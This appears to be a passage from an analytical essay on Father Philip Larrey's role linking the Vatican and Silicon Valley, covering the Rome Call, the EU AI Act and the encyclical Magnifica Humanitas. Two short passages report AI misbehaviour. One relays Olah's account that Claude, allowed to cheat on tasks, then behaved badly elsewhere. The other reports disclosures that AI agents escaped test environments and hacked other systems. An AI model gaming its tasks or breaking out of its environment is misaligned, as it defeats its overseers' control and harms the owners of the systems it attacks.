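Another objection is that technology companies get a reputation for ethics just by visiting Rome. Wachtel (2026) wrote in *Why Silicon Valley Is Turning to the Catholic Church* that talks with the Church could help repair the industry's "dismal reputation", and that photographs with Pope Francis had become a rite of passage for its chief executives. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that advocates of AI regulation were sceptical when Anthropic and OpenAI met religious groups for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. Larrey's forums are open to the same suspicion, since some of their sponsors also got places on the panels.

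Wachtel reports that some Catholics have refused to work with the big technology companies. Others object to the way the Church talks about AI. Michael Hanby, a professor at the John Paul II Institute in Washington, told him that AI is more than a tool, because it shapes its users in ways they don't always choose. His objection applies to Larrey, who told Inside the Vatican that AI is a tool for good or evil and that "It depends on us." The encyclical is closer to Hanby's view. AI and Faith's *The Engagements of Silicon Valley with the Vatican* quotes Leo's statement that "technology is never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of those who design, finance, regulate and use it. Larrey also told Catholic News Service that people who depend on chatbots become lazy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything depends on the user.

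The wish for good publicity cannot explain all of the visits, however. The Minerva Dialogues keep participants' remarks anonymous, which Religion News Service said protects people who don't want to tie their companies to "the Catholic brand". Schmidt has attended and has said little about it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether an executive promised anything in Rome or kept the promise.

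Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, an adviser to Pope Leo, admitted to Wachtel that companies might manipulate the relationship, but he still thought the Church should "stay in the game" and try to persuade people. Éric Salobir of the Minerva Dialogues compared opposing AI to disagreeing with the rain, saying "you will still be wet". The comparison is poor because AI, unlike rain, is the result of people's decisions.

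A better defence of friendly dialogue is an example of it reaching the people who train a model. Olah told Wachtel that when Anthropic's researchers let Claude cheat on tasks, it went on to behave badly in other ways, perhaps because it had concluded that it was a bad character. Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest trained in computer science, suggested teaching Claude the Catholic idea of mercy, which holds that a bad act does not make someone a bad person. Olah was considering it, and someone at Anthropic was emailing McGuire about once a week. The suggestion may come to nothing, but it gave the engineers something to try, which the question "Does this promote human flourishing?" rarely does.

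### The EU's AI Act

An intermediary can also carry the industry's arguments to the Church. Larrey's comments to Angelus on the European Union's AI Act are a good test of whether he does. He almost certainly gave the interview in September or October 2024, because he says the Act, which took effect on 1 August 2024, had done so recently, and he mentions an upcoming conference at the end of October.

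Larrey said the Act demands that anyone interacting with an AI "must know exactly how the AI is operating". According to him, Altman says meeting this demand would take so much time, money and expertise that it would set innovation back several years.

The Act contains no such duty, but it does require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must give the organisations using them enough information to interpret the results. Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask what part the AI played. No company could meet the duty Larrey described, because even developers do not fully understand how large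 models work.

The actual law gives Altman's complaint much less support than the law Larrey described, which would have made it reasonable. Writing documentation costs money, but it is hard to see how it could cause a delay of several years. Altman's best-known public objection, in May 2023, concerned a draft that might have put OpenAI's models in the high-risk class. He said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but withdrew the threat within days.

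Larrey also suggested that the EU should perhaps have included some of the people building these platforms when it wrote the Act. But they had plenty of chances to make their case. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to soften the draft, with some success.

Larrey called the law probably the best attempt to regulate AI so far, and he was not campaigning against it. He seems to have repeated what he had heard. But he gave Catholic readers an exaggerated version of the duty along with a company's objection to it, an easy mistake for someone who talks mainly to executives.

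### "Completely fenced in"

In the same interview, Larrey passed on private assurances about safety from Hassabis and Altman. He said he had asked Hassabis whether he was worried that AI could "go off the rails", and Hassabis replied that he had built in so many safeguards that misuse was impossible. Altman "told me the same, that ChatGPT is completely fenced in". Larrey added that Hassabis knows nothing is really impossible, but Larrey still offered both answers as grounds for confidence. He also said he could "speak for some of the platforms in the U.S."

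Altman had sounded less confident a year earlier. Larrey told the National Catholic Register in June 2023 that Altman worried most that some "malevolent force" might use OpenAI's technology for evil, for instance by getting hold of nuclear codes. Altman may have trusted his safeguards more by 2024, or Larrey may have remembered only the reassuring part of a longer answer.

The assurances were too strong even then. In February 2024 OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts used by hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. More serious evidence came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December. These disclosures show that a general promise about safeguards gives very little assurance once a company builds something new. They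 do not show that Altman lied in 2024, because the agents were later and more capable systems than the ChatGPT he was describing. They also don't involve Google, so they provide little evidence about Hassabis's safeguards.

Larrey could have asked what the safeguards were, who had tested them outside the company and what would count as a failure. Without those details, a listener can't check an assurance, however honest the speaker is. The companies' disclosures, which were embarrassing to make, are better evidence than what an executive tells a friend.

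### Whether machines can reason

Larrey's deepest disagreement with some of his contacts is about what machines are. "Computers can't reason and they never will be able to," he told Angelus. He would like a separate vocabulary for what they do, and has suggested "self-understanding (artificial) agency" as a term for machine consciousness.

The argument behind this is old. As Mallett (2025) summarises it in *Is Artificial Intelligence Impossible?*, human beings can abstract, universalise and choose freely, but mere matter cannot, so part of human nature is not material. For example, every triangle on paper has a particular size and shape, but the idea of a triangle covers all of them. Aquinas concluded that no bodily organ could grasp such an idea by itself. On this reasoning, a computer could not either, because it is entirely physical.

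Critics answer that physical things can stand for general ideas, as the printed word "triangle" does. A follower of Aquinas will reply that ink, like the symbols in a computer, means something only because minds give it a meaning. The dispute then depends on whether a physical system could ever have meanings of its own. Anyone who thinks the human brain is such a system will reject the argument at this step.

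AI's mathematical results do not settle whether machines reason. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. By 2026 AI was also proving results that mathematicians had not managed to prove. A proof's validity does not depend on whether its author understood it. Larrey considers reasoning an act of the intellect, so he can accept the proofs and still deny that the machines reasoned.

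Larrey's position is compatible with anything a machine might do, so evidence of what machines do can't refute it, and it can't predict what they will do. Someone who heard in 2024 that computers would never reason might well have expected them to do badly at problems that require original proofs, and would have been wrong. Nor can his position predict whether machines will be safe. Larrey told Angelus that he doesn't think AIs have a will like ours, but an AI without one can still break into a computer.

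Larrey has sometimes also made a claim that evidence could refute. He told Thomas and Joseph that people would always be able to tell humans from machines, although it was becoming harder. His argument about the soul doesn't support this claim, because it implies that even a perfect imitation would have no soul.

### Consciousness and Larrey's hope

People at Anthropic leave open the separate question of whether AI is conscious. Olah said at the Vatican that his team keeps finding "evidence of introspection" in AI models, along with internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. "I don't know what that means," he added. Larrey told Angelus News that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, could not rule out that Claude is conscious. Others in the industry are closer to Larrey's view. National Catholic Register's *AI Has No Soul* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI,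 as saying of today's models, "There is nothing inside".

Larrey disagrees with Anthropic because he believes self-awareness comes from the immortal soul, which only human beings have. Pope Leo reaches a similar conclusion about machines. In a passage of the encyclical quoted in Santa Clara University's *Do you think you understand AI consciousness*, he writes that AI systems have no body, "do not feel joy or pain" and "do not understand what they produce".

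Larrey's argument has a gap, even on Aquinas's terms. Aquinas thought that animals feel pain and pleasure although their souls die with their bodies. An immortal soul may be necessary for abstract thought and self-awareness, but on this view a dog can suffer without one. So the argument does not rule out the joy and fear that Olah was talking about. Larrey would need a different argument for that, perhaps that only a living body can feel, as Leo's remark about the body suggests.

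Angelus News asked Larrey whether the gap between Olah and the pope was too wide to bridge. He said it would probably "work itself out" because AIs would seem less and less conscious as they developed, but added, "At least that's my hope."

His earlier remarks suggest the opposite. In 2024 he told Angelus that AIs were getting better at simulating affection and closeness. He mentioned Caryn Marjorie, who had trained a chatbot to imitate her and made $70,000 in a week from followers who paid to talk to it. How conscious a chatbot seems also depends partly on its maker, who can train it to talk about its feelings or to deny having any. A company could therefore make its models seem less conscious without anyone learning more about what goes on inside them.

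The hope could still come true in another way, if researchers found an ordinary explanation for the signs of introspection. Olah and Larrey might then agree that Claude is not conscious. But Olah's view would rest on evidence about one model and could change with a new one, while Larrey would have held his view whatever the researchers found. Larrey has a practical reason not to press the point in the meantime. He told Angelus News he has learned that if you tell people in Silicon Valley a machine will never be conscious, "that's what they're going to try and do".

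## How far his work reached the Rome Call and later Vatican teaching

The Vatican's best-known agreement with technology companies is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short statement of principles that the Pontifical Academy for Life launched on 28 February 2020. Larrey recommends it but probably did not help create it, although journalists often present him as the Vatican's link to Silicon Valley.

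The first signatories were Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the academy's president; Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; John Kelly, an executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization; and Paola Pisano for the Italian government. Paglia also read out a speech by Pope Francis. In the press release, which the Call's website reposted as *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), Paglia called the signing "not a culmination, but a starting point" and said that joining would involve costs for companies.

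### What the signatories agreed to

The full text, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), has parts on ethics, education and rights. It ends with six principles of "algor-ethics", the sponsors' word for the ethical use of AI:

- Transparency: AI systems must in principle be explainable.
- Inclusion: developers must consider everyone's needs, so that everyone can benefit.
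- Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- Impartiality: nobody should create bias or act on it.
- Reliability: AI systems must work reliably.
- Security and privacy: AI systems must work securely and respect users' privacy.

In more specific passages, the Rome Call says people should know when they are dealing with a machine and calls for new regulation of riskier technologies such as facial recognition. It also proposes considering a "duty of explanation" covering an algorithm's purpose as well as how it reaches decisions. This duty is closer than anything in the EU's AI Act to the rule that Larrey wrongly attributed to the Act. Yet he praised the Rome Call within weeks of passing on Sam Altman's complaint about such a rule.

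A company can accept the Call more easily than a law because signing is voluntary. The Rome Call's *Join Us* page asks organisations to make concrete commitments, promote the principles and report what they have done. It mentions no inspections, deadlines or penalties.

Kahn (2020), in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, pointed out other weaknesses on the day of the signing. The signatories had not settled whether a system must be explainable to its makers, its users or the people it affects, and researchers disagree about how to measure reliability. Neither Microsoft nor IBM had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud services. Microsoft had recently won a large Pentagon computing contract, and Kahn thought some of the military's work, such as targeted drone killings, might not fit the Vatican's principles.

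### Who joined later

Universities and religious leaders joined the Rome Call in groups. Eight universities signed in October 2022 during a summit at Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana, according to the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. The Rome Call's account of that day (2023) lists speeches by Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. The academy took the Call to Hiroshima in July 2024, and the Holy See Press Office (2024) announced that 16 more religious leaders would sign there.

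Large technology companies were slower to sign the Rome Call. Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed in 2024 and met Francis privately, as ABC News reported in *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge to ensure ethical use*. The chipmaker Qualcomm signed in June 2025, and the software company Salesforce followed in October.

Google, the company Larrey has dealt with most visibly, does not seem to have signed. Kahn noted in 2020 that Google, Facebook and Amazon were not among the signatories. When Salesforce joined, the Rome Call (2025) named Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the global technology leaders that had already signed. As of December 2026, the latest news on the Rome Call's home page does not mention Google signing. Larrey's friendship with Eric Schmidt could hardly have changed this, since Schmidt had stepped down as Alphabet's executive chairman two years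 before the Call.

Cisco and Salesforce both had speakers at Larrey's 2019 forum, and Tae Yoo, formerly of Cisco, sits on his foundation's board. Those contacts may have made the companies more comfortable with the Vatican, but there is no evidence that Larrey or Yoo was involved in either company's signing of the Rome Call.

### Larrey's part in the Call

Larrey's known links to Paglia date from after the launch. Paglia opened the foundation's 2022 forum. In April of that year, the two men and the philosopher Silvano Tagliagambe spoke together about the natural environment and the digital world at a festival of science and philosophy in Foligno, in central Italy.

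The National Catholic Register wrote in 2023 that Larrey had "worked closely with Vatican officials" who had organised high-level AI conferences over the previous two years, but it did not name the conferences. He may have helped with the interfaith signing of January 2023, which falls in that period, but the description would also fit his own forum two months earlier.

Larrey seems never to have claimed a share in the Rome Call. In a 2024 interview with the newspaper of Boston College, his employer, he was asked about the Church's influence on AI rules and praised the Call as Paglia's initiative. The paper's editors would have been glad to report any role he had in writing it.

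His CV, also from Boston College, likewise suggests that he did not attend the Rome Call's signing. It includes events he attended only as an observer, such as a conference on development at the Casina Pio IV in December 2019, but lists nothing between Davos in January 2020 and a privacy panel in Geneva dated 3 March. This gap is not proof, because the CV also omits Schmidt's papal audience, but the signing was a public event of the kind he usually recorded. He is also not among the 19 people on the Rome Call's *Endorsers* page, though such a short list can't include everyone who supports the Call.

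Other people have a much better claim to the Rome Call than Larrey does. Pegoraro and Curzel (2023), writing from inside the academy and its AI foundation, attribute the idea to Francis and Paglia. Periódico Avenida, a Spanish-language newspaper, describes a working relationship between Paglia and Smith, which gave the academy its own route to Microsoft.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who trained as an engineer and belongs to the academy, supplied much of the thinking. In the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*, he argues that if a machine can refuse someone a loan, engineers must give it human values in a form it can compute, as well as code to execute. The Lab's summary of his argument does not explain how they should do this.

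### Other routes from Silicon Valley to Rome

The Vatican's interest in AI had sources besides Larrey. In December 2021 Bishop Paul Tighe, then secretary of the Pontifical Council for Culture, told Green that the Minerva Dialogues were "the first thing that really raised the topic" seriously with Vatican officials (*The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*, Green 2022). He called Éric Salobir, the priest behind the dialogues, a bridge between the industry and the Vatican.

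Tighe described several other influences. Some European business leaders approached Francis, who asked Tighe to follow up. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences held conferences on AI at the urging of its scientists, and Vatican diplomats kept encountering the subject at international organisations. Tighe did not name Larrey in this account, but he said that a few people from Rome's pontifical universities attended the early Minerva meetings. Larrey taught at one of these universities and could have been among them.

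The Minerva talks were private, but in September 2019 Tighe's council and Cardinal Turkson's dicastery held a much more public conference, "The Common Good in the Digital Age". *Here's What Happened When Reid Hoffman and Other Tech Bigwigs Went to the Vatican* (Lyman, 2019) lists people from Facebook, Mozilla, Western Digital and Accenture among the participants. Hoffman joked that he liked to invest in companies that play to one of the seven deadly sins, which in LinkedIn's case was greed.

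Gavin Corn, who ran cybersecurity at Facebook but was speaking for himself, described a harder case to the conference. After a gunman streamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook blocked 1.5 million copies of the video in a day, but it still spread. Corn said everyone agreed that nobody should show it, but the company could not act fast enough. Larrey tries to encourage good intentions, but they would not have solved that problem.

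Francis warned the participants that AI without moral principles could lead to "a new form of barbarism". Five months later the academy launched the Rome Call. Turkson already supported Larrey's foundation, but Larrey does not list the conference on his CV.

Brendan McGuire, another priest and a former technology executive, built a more permanent link in California. In 2019 he co-founded the Institute for Technology, Ethics and Culture, which Mares describes in *Meet the Silicon Valley priest advising tech companies on artificial intelligence ethics* as a partnership between Santa Clara University's ethics centre and what is now the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education. Brian Green, who interviewed Tighe, directs technology ethics at the centre. Larrey recommended the institute's handbook for companies to the Register in 2023, so he evidently regarded these people as allies.

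McGuire told Crux that he, Tighe and Green had held a two-day session, one day with Anthropic and the other with companies including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic later invited him to advise on Claude's ethics. Larrey pointed out to Angelus that Tighe and Green appear in the acknowledgements of Claude's "constitution", which sets out how Claude should think and behave. The acknowledgement does not show what they changed, if anything, but it is published evidence that Church people commented on a document Anthropic uses to shape its AI. Nothing comparable exists for Larrey.

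The spread of Larrey's favourite phrases also does not establish his influence. "Human-centered AI" and "human flourishing" are now common in Vatican speeches, but Tighe remarked in 2021 that secular groups were already using similar language and that it was strong in Catholic social teaching. Benanti also uses "human-centered". Larrey and the others could all have taken the words from Catholic social teaching or from the engineers.

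### The commission and the encyclical

Tighe had complained that the Vatican "is not the most coordinated administrative unit". He hoped that the Secretariat of State, its central policy office, would bring everyone working on AI together. In May 2026 Pope Leo set up a commission to do this. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), that dicastery coordinates the commission for its first year, through Cardinal Michael Czerny, and the Secretariat of State only observes.

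Three other dicasteries and three pontifical academies, including the two most involved with AI, also have representatives in the group. They share information about their projects and about rules for using AI inside the Holy See, and they help local churches. Larrey holds no Vatican office, so he has no obvious place in the group.

On 25 May Leo became the first pope to present an encyclical himself when he introduced *Magnifica Humanitas* (National Catholic Reporter, 2026). He called for robust regulation of AI and asked developers to work for the common good rather than profit (PBS NewsHour, *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, 2026). He also warned against for-profit companies taking control of digital life away from governments (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

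Chris Olah of Anthropic sat among the cardinals and theologians. Crux reported that critics saw the only seat given to a company as a kind of award for Anthropic, and that a Vatican official replied, "You can't invite everyone." McGuire said the company had earned the place through its safety work, and claimed that it employed 60 of the world's hundred or so engineers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. His worldwide total looks too low, but Anthropic has one of the largest teams in the field.

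The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that an advance copy of the text alarmed Olah, particularly Leo's rejection of AI consciousness. Olah proposed withdrawing Anthropic from the event, then decided that he had a responsibility to voice his concerns. Larrey fears that plain disagreement will drive technologists away, but Olah attended even though Leo kept the passage.

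Larrey seems to have had no part in the invitation. He told Angelus that he wished people like Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had been there with Olah. Altman is one of the contacts he mentions most often, but the company that came had worked closely with Tighe, McGuire and Green.

### Larrey's reading, and Silicon Valley's

Weeks before the encyclical came out, Larrey told a conference at DePaul University in Chicago that Leo had a "fresh" and "humane" approach to AI. Gervasini reports in *DePaul University conference on Pope Leo draws conversation about AI, human dignity* that Larrey dwelt on the pope's phrase "soulless machine" and on the search for immortality, both long-standing interests of his.

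Afterwards Larrey told Angelus that the document was "more about the social doctrine of the Church than it is about AI". By his count only two chapters deal with AI, and they are "not terribly specific". He thought Leo had to explain the Church's view of the person before discussing how people relate to machines. Larrey rejected descriptions of Leo as either afraid of technology or enthusiastic about it.

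This is a fair summary of a long text, but in the interview Larrey did not mention regulation, the demand most likely to affect his contacts' businesses. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, noticed that demand at once. He praised Leo's concern for dignity but asked how anyone would stop governments from using regulatory powers to censor and control people.

Larrey expected many in Silicon Valley to ignore the encyclical, partly because it was long and written in what he calls "Vaticanese". Silicon Valley's reaction in the first days was as he expected. UDLAP's *Why Silicon Valley is Ignoring the Pope's Massive New AI Warning* (2026), a Mexican university's digest of a New York Times report, called it "markedly dismissive".

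By September reactions were more mixed. McLellan (2026) reported that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had written that the encyclical "lays a strong foundation for the work that needs to be done". Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, had met Leo and then written to the heads of eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to ask how they would align their technology with the encyclical. The investor Peter Thiel responded with hostility, saying that Leo was acting as a "Chinese communist agent".

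Larrey underestimated how widely people would discuss the encyclical, but his doubt about the executives who build AI may still prove correct. Gates no longer runs Microsoft, Khanna is a politician, and McLellan mentions no replies to the letters. Praise would not settle whether Larrey was right unless a company also changed something it was doing. Elham Tabassi, who directs an AI programme at the Brookings Institution in Washington, doubted that the document would lead to legislation.

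### Can the Church shape a global framework?

Larrey told Angelus in 2024 that the world needs a global framework for AI but will probably never have one. When Boston College asked him later that autumn whether the Church could meaningfully influence such a framework, he said, "The short answer is yes," explaining that no universally accepted norms existed and that the Church was well placed to contribute.

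The answers are compatible if he meant that the Church can influence whatever partial rules emerge. He gave the lack of agreed norms as a reason for confidence, but it is also a sign that agreement is hard to reach. Companies and governments have strong reasons to resist limits that their rivals might not accept.

The Church can take part through the Holy See's diplomats at the UN and other international bodies. In May 2025 the Holy See Mission (2025) cited the Rome Call's principles in a statement in New York. The Call may be a weak restraint on companies, but it gives those diplomats a text that Microsoft, IBM and leaders of many religions have accepted. In September 2026 Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, called for international cooperation on AI, as The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI* reports.

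On 30 October Leo addressed a meeting of the Academy for Life whose guests included Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI companies. Marcus quotes him as warning that people who treat AI as a race risk "forgetting those who are left behind". According to Catholic World News, Leo also said that many of the ethical principles were already known and the world now needed institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. The academy can evidently work with companies as well as listen to their critics. The Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026) describes a conference that the academy organised with the consulting firm Deloitte in May.

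Tighe had suggested in 2021 that countries and religions that cannot agree on what AI is for might still agree on a few things nobody should use it for, much as the human rights tradition established certain prohibitions. Such an agreement would fall well short of the framework Larrey wants, but it would not require everyone to share his idea of flourishing.
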